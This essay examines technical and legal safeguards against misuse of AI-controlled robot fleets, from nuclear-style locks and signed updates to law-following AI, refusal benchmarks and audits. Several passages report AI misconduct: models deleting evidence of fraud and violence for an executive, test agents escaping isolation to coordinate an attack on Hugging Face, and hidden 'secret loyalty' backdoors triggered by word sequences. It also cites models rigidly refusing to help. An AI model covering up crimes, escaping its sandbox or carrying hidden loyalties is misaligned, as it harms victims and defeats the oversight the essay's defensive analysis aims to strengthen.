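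Remote shutdown works well against thieves, as it did with the tractors stolen from Melitopol. Designers also have to decide what a robot does when it loses contact with its base. If it stops, an enemy can halt an army by jamming the radio, but if it carries on, nobody can recall it. One compromise is to give robots permission to operate that expires after a few hours unless headquarters renews it. It would also make sense to require fewer approvals to stop robots than to start them. For example, any one of five keyholders might be able to halt the fleet, while three would have to agree to restart it. This seems right for robots at home, but in an invasion it would let a single traitor disarm the country, so an army might prefer to require two keyholders for a shutdown.

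Signed updates prevent outsiders from installing their own software. The maker attaches a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the robot rejects any update without a valid one. The signature proves where the update came from but not that it is safe. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had inserted malicious code into network software from the American firm SolarWinds before the company signed it. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, including several US government departments. An army could require a second signature from its own engineers, but this would help only if they understood the code well enough to recognize and reject a harmful update.

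Each entry in a tamper-evident log of orders contains a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so if anyone alters an old order, the fingerprints no longer match. The owner could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless an outside body, such as a court, regularly receives the latest fingerprint. A log cannot stop a massacre, but officers may hesitate if they know a judge can later read their orders.

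Attackers have defeated real versions of most of these devices, so an army should expect the devices to delay misuse and make it harder, but not to rule it out.

### How nuclear weapons got their locks

In 1960 members of a congressional committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft that were ready to take off. In some cases the only safeguard against a foreign pilot using the bomb was one American sentry with a rifle. The bombs were legally in American custody, but the committee doubted that legal custody would provide much control in a crisis.

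Engineers at American weapons laboratories developed a lock that interrupted the arming circuit until someone entered the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, later known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

The armed services disliked the idea. Commanders feared that a lock might fail, or that an attack might kill the people who had the codes before they could send them. Some resented the suggestion that officers could not be trusted. The air force did not put such locks on its bombers until the 1970s, and American submarine crews could physically launch their missiles without a code from outside until the late 1990s. Britain relied on trust for even longer. The Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like one for a bicycle lock until 1998, and British submarine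 crews can still launch their missiles without a code from London.

According to a well-known story, the launch code for America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000. The story comes from Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s who later became a prominent critic of nuclear policy. He wrote that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros so that nothing could delay a launch, that the crews' checklist included making sure the dials still read zero, and that this lasted until 1977. The air force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman. No public document settles the matter. The story also concerns only the launch system of one type of missile, so it does not show that the locks on the bombs in Europe were useless.

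If Blair was right, the service installed the locks as ordered but left them open. Even if he was wrong, an inspector who confirms that every robot has a lock learns very little without knowing who sets the code.

Armies would probably raise the same objections to locks on robots, and they would have a stronger case. A president may never have to decide on a nuclear launch, while a commander in a robot war might need permission to fire hundreds of times a day. If every request went to the capital, the army would lose. If each local commander had a standing code instead, the lock would protect against theft but not against a disloyal commander.

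### An AI that refuses unlawful orders

None of these devices can tell whether an order is lawful. A president with all the right codes could use the robots to arrest the opposition. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, should refuse to act illegally even when the person they work for orders it.

They contrast this with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their master and treat the law only as a source of risk. A henchman would avoid many crimes because they might get its master into trouble, but would commit those it expected to go undetected. If its master were a ruler with legal immunity, it would have little reason to obey the law.

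O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the danger with a prison. A warden forges a doctor's note to deny medicine to a prisoner who insulted a guard, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue him under American civil-rights law. If the warden is an AI system, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, because the law does not count the system as a person, the state may be immune, and the staff who withheld the medicine were deceived. Since punishment after the event is so weak here, O'Keefe and colleagues want the government to use only AI agents already shown to follow the law.

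Older proposals involved translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead rely on modern AI's ability to read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language and keep up with changes. They care far more about preventing murder and breaches of the constitution than about preventing jaywalking, and they do not insist on perfect obedience to every law.

The article covers agents that work through a computer and leaves robotics aside as a separate, slower-moving field, although it mentions that government agents might operate military drones. To decide whether it may shoot a man, a robot would have to know the law on self-defence and also recognise whether the object in his hand is a gun. It may well make more mistakes about the object than about the law.

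### Orders of doubtful legality

Suppose a government declares an emergency and orders its robots to clear a square before any court has reviewed the decree. The robots could rely on their own reading of the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an AI might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They find it more appealing for the AI to predict what a court would decide. When making this prediction, the AI would have to ignore illegitimate ways of influencing the result, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence. This method has a gap, because many rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to come before a court. The AI might consult human lawyers in hard cases, but doing so often would make it much slower.

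The AI would also need a threshold for refusing orders, since it would be useless if it refused every order that might conceivably be illegal. If the robots refuse any order they consider more likely than not to be illegal, the whole fleet would refuse an order it rated 60% likely to be illegal but obey one it rated 40% likely. A ruler would then only need an argument that lowered one program's estimate by 20 points, whereas with human battalions he would have to persuade many commanders. It seems safer to let the threshold depend on whether the action can be undone. Robots that doubt an order's legality could guard a building while a judge decides, but they should not fire on a crowd.

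### When the law is the problem

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislators wrote existing laws for humans, and that acts which are harmless when people do them may be harmful when AI systems do them at great speed or scale. For example, ten thousand robots, each standing lawfully on a pavement, could close a city centre. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine.

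Captured courts are a greater danger. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, describes how elected leaders become dictators by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and then changing the law. Venezuela is his main example. Robots that predicted court decisions would become more obedient to such a leader with every judge he appointed.

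Honest courts could also cause problems. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a single district judge whose ruling changes the behaviour of every law-following AI in the country at once, putting enormous pressure on the judge. They suggest that a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country should hear such cases first. They leave open whether Congress could require the executive's AI systems to reject the president's own interpretation of the law. If Congress could not, the safeguard would be least effective against the president, whom it most needs to restrain.

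Law-following AI would be most useful against people who break the law to seize power. It would do little to restrain those who already make the law, even when the law is unjust. The march in Leipzig in October 1989 was unauthorised, so robots that followed East German law might well have dispersed it. In Beijing that year, a government with the constitutional power to declare martial law did so, and law-following robots would probably have enforced it without General Xu's doubts. Such robots might have done better in Moscow in 1991, since the plotters who detained Gorbachev had no legal right to his office.

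Today's language models seem to follow rules too rigidly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that they refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. A conscript who looks away when a family slips past a checkpoint also breaks the law, and few people would want to prevent every such act. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports similar worries from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and automatic compliance could give full force to rules that legislators never expected anyone to apply strictly.

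The workshop also discussed war, where a weapon that is too permissive kills civilians, and one that is too cautious may refuse to attack a lawful target and get the soldiers who rely on it killed. Commanders have to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and nobody has managed to reduce that judgment to a calculation. States also disagree about when a civilian who helps an army becomes a lawful target. For these reasons, armies may accept law-following AI in policing and guard duty well before they accept it in combat. The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic suggests that a supplier whose AI might decline orders also risks losing its military contracts.

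### Tests of refusal in 2025 and 2026

Models seem most reliable when an order is blatantly illegal. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) gave eight leading models prompts that explicitly violated the law of war, and most models refused them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of law-following AI, reports that the test used 322 prompts and that most models refused more than 90% of them, but it describes such refusals as fragile.

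Models did much worse when the crime was part of an ordinary job. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) put 16 models in charge of monitoring messages at an invented company. Their instructions were to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to confront the chief executive and then called for help, bleeding, from the basement. The chief executive wrote that he had dealt with the employee "permanently" and asked the model to delete the employee's messages. Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, or 66%, and in 85 of these they explicitly wrote that they were covering up fraud or violence.

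Seven models deleted the messages every time and four never did. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs, while the same company's older GPT-4.1 obeyed in all ten. This suggests training can produce a model that refuses, at least in a scenario this extreme. But the experiment used a single prompt, the models may have recognised the scenario as a test, and their makers have since released newer models.

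*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) covers requests that are closer to the danger of a coup. It tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help in shifting power and 192 control requests that affected nobody's power. The models refused 23.6% of the requests in which the user would take power from someone else. Encouragingly, they refused more often when more was at stake, from 13.8% when the loser was an individual to 41.3% when it was a whole society, but they still helped in most cases. The requests did not specify the user's methods, and many were not illegal, so an AI that followed the law perfectly would also have agreed to some of them.

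Refusals also depended on details that should not matter. The models refused slightly less often when asked to help others take power from the United States than when asked to help American users take it from others. Individual models refused much more often in some languages than in others, so an army would have to test its robots in every language they might receive orders in.

*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) suggests the opposite about scale. It tested ten models on illegal requests in Chinese and American settings and found that most helped with many of them. The models were less safe when a request threatened society than when it threatened a person or property. The two studies used different kinds of request, so both may be right, but together they give little reason to assume that models will be strictest when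 the potential harm is greatest.

Counting refusals is also an incomplete test. *WARBENCH* (2026) found that a model's refusal rate does not predict whether its other answers obey the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions based on American military doctrine and found systematic failures. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measured how often models chose civilian targets in simulated conflicts, since a model that refuses one flagrant order may still drift into unlawful choices over a campaign. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents break European law while carrying out harmless requests.

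None of these tests appears to have made a physical robot carry out an unlawful order. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt, Azeem and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, but it evaluated the language models that might steer a robot. According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Robots also have cameras, motors and other software that may fail separately, so a model's refusal in a text conversation is only indirect evidence of how a robot with a rifle would act.

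Armies may not be doing this testing either. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and that their tests of whether a model is safe to sell don't cover international law or military decisions.

### Auditing for secret loyalty

Tests of this kind cannot rule out a secret loyalty, because a disloyal model would behave perfectly until it received its signal. If the signal were four words in a particular order from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^16 possible sequences, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need more than 300 years to test them all.

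An auditor therefore needs access to the data and instructions used to train the model, a record of who changed them, and the model itself, so that the auditor can examine its internal workings as well as its answers. If other AI systems helped to train the model, the auditor has to check those too, because they could have passed on their own loyalties. The auditor must also be able to confirm that the robots run the version that passed the audit.

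An exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025 shows how much access to a model matters when looking for hidden objectives. Researchers trained a model to have one and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. A real conspirator would try much harder to hide the evidence than these researchers did.

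Auditing becomes harder still if the maker is far ahead of everyone else. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, perhaps for those systems' whole working lives. Outsiders then cannot use the products on sale to judge the risks of the internal systems. A company head could use an unreleased system to design a secret loyalty, and auditors would have to look for it with weaker tools. They could ask to borrow the company's best AI, but it might have the same loyalty. A competitor's AI would be more trustworthy but probably less able to find the loyalty.

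Stix and colleagues recommend that companies share information about internal systems with selected government agencies, and set up bodies to oversee how those systems are used. Auditors would then at least know what kind of systems they have to check. Governments could also refuse to put any AI into armed robots until independent experts are able to evaluate it. That might delay progress by a year or two, which a government would find hard to accept if it thought a rival was about to attack.

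Auditors would also have to find nearly every disloyal robot. Davidson argues in the AXRP interview that a plotter could succeed if 10% of the machines were secretly loyal to him and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Those 90% could all be law-following robots that had correctly refused to join the coup. Some of them would have to act against the plotter to stop it, and someone would need the authority to order this.

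### One channel to many robots

Remote shutdown, updates and audits work better when somebody can reach the whole fleet at once through a single channel, but an intruder who gained control of that channel could do the same.

In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese firm Unitree. It let an intruder take complete control of a robot, which could then automatically infect other vulnerable robots nearby. Earlier that year, researchers had reported that an older Unitree robot dog, the Go1, came with an undocumented remote-access service. Anyone with the key to the service could reach every Go1 that was online. Unitree said it had shut down the service, and later said it had fixed most of the problems behind the September flaw.

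Nobody is known to have used either weakness to hurt people, and a few thousand robot dogs would have little military power. But the combination is worrying for larger fleets, because one mistake by a manufacturer can let a stranger control every robot of a certain type. Fear of such takeovers was one reason for the American import ban. Buying domestic robots would not remove the danger, since American makers can also write faulty software. A state monopoly would increase the danger if it led the government to standardise on one model.

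An army could give each brigade's robots a separate key and a different control system. As with buying from several suppliers, this would make a small breach more likely and the loss of the whole fleet much less likely. Flaws would also take longer to repair, because engineers would have to fix and test each system separately. The best compromise may be to let headquarters send a stop command to every robot but let only the brigades send other commands. An intruder at headquarters could then paralyse the army, which would be disastrous in a war, but could not turn it on the population.

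### Machines that act against everyone's orders

People may misuse obedient machines, but machines may also do harm that nobody ordered. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, and were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world. In its *Brief independent investigation*, published in August, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

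These were software agents, not robots, but no employee had told them to attack Hugging Face. If the American government had owned OpenAI and used the same training and test, the agents would presumably have done the same thing. A public owner without competitors might have tested more slowly and built a better enclosure. But it might also have kept the incident secret, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with its cooling tests, and Hugging Face might never have made its own disclosure on 16 July.

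Law-following AI does not solve this problem by itself. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that developers do not yet know how to make AI systems that reliably do what their principals intend. Teaching an AI to obey the law depends on much the same skill, so an AI that ignores its owner's instructions may well ignore the law too.

The most helpful safeguards do not need the AI's cooperation. A physical switch between a robot's computer and its weapon still works when the software goes wrong, provided that a person has to close it. An army could also keep charged batteries in locked rooms, so that a fleet that stopped obeying orders would run out of power within a few hours. But robots like Atlas can replace their own batteries, and customers pay for this kind of independence, which gives people fewer opportunities to stop a fleet.

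A second AI could also monitor the robots and report problems. O'Keefe and colleagues note that several promising safety proposals use trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones. The monitoring system would itself have to be trustworthy, and the 700 agents that joined the July attack are a reason not to assume that machines will restrain one another.

### Who chooses the rule

The locks that Kennedy ordered moved power from officers and allies to the president. They make it much harder for a rogue officer to use a bomb, but they cannot stop a president from ordering an attack, because they are designed to open on his orders. The same lock on a robot army would give one person secure control of a force that he could use at home, so a would-be dictator might be eager to have it.

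A lock enforces whatever rule its keyholder chooses, so its value as a check depends on who can appoint and dismiss the keyholder. The same is true of the official who signs updates, the auditor who looks for secret loyalties and the body that decides whether an AI follows the law well enough to serve in the army. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that AI chips could be built to run only agents certified as law-following, and that Congress could require the government to use only such chips. A president would find it hard to get round this quickly. But if he could replace the head of the certifying body, he could get agents loyal to him certified, and the chips would then run them and might block everyone else's.

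Technical safeguards can still strengthen an institution that already works. In 1973 two officials refused Nixon's order to dismiss the special prosecutor, but the third carried it out. If the robots' locks need keys from people the president did not appoint and cannot dismiss, he cannot simply move on to the next official. He would have to change the law, persuade the keyholders or have engineers open up the robots one by one, and each would take time and need help from people who might refuse or warn others.
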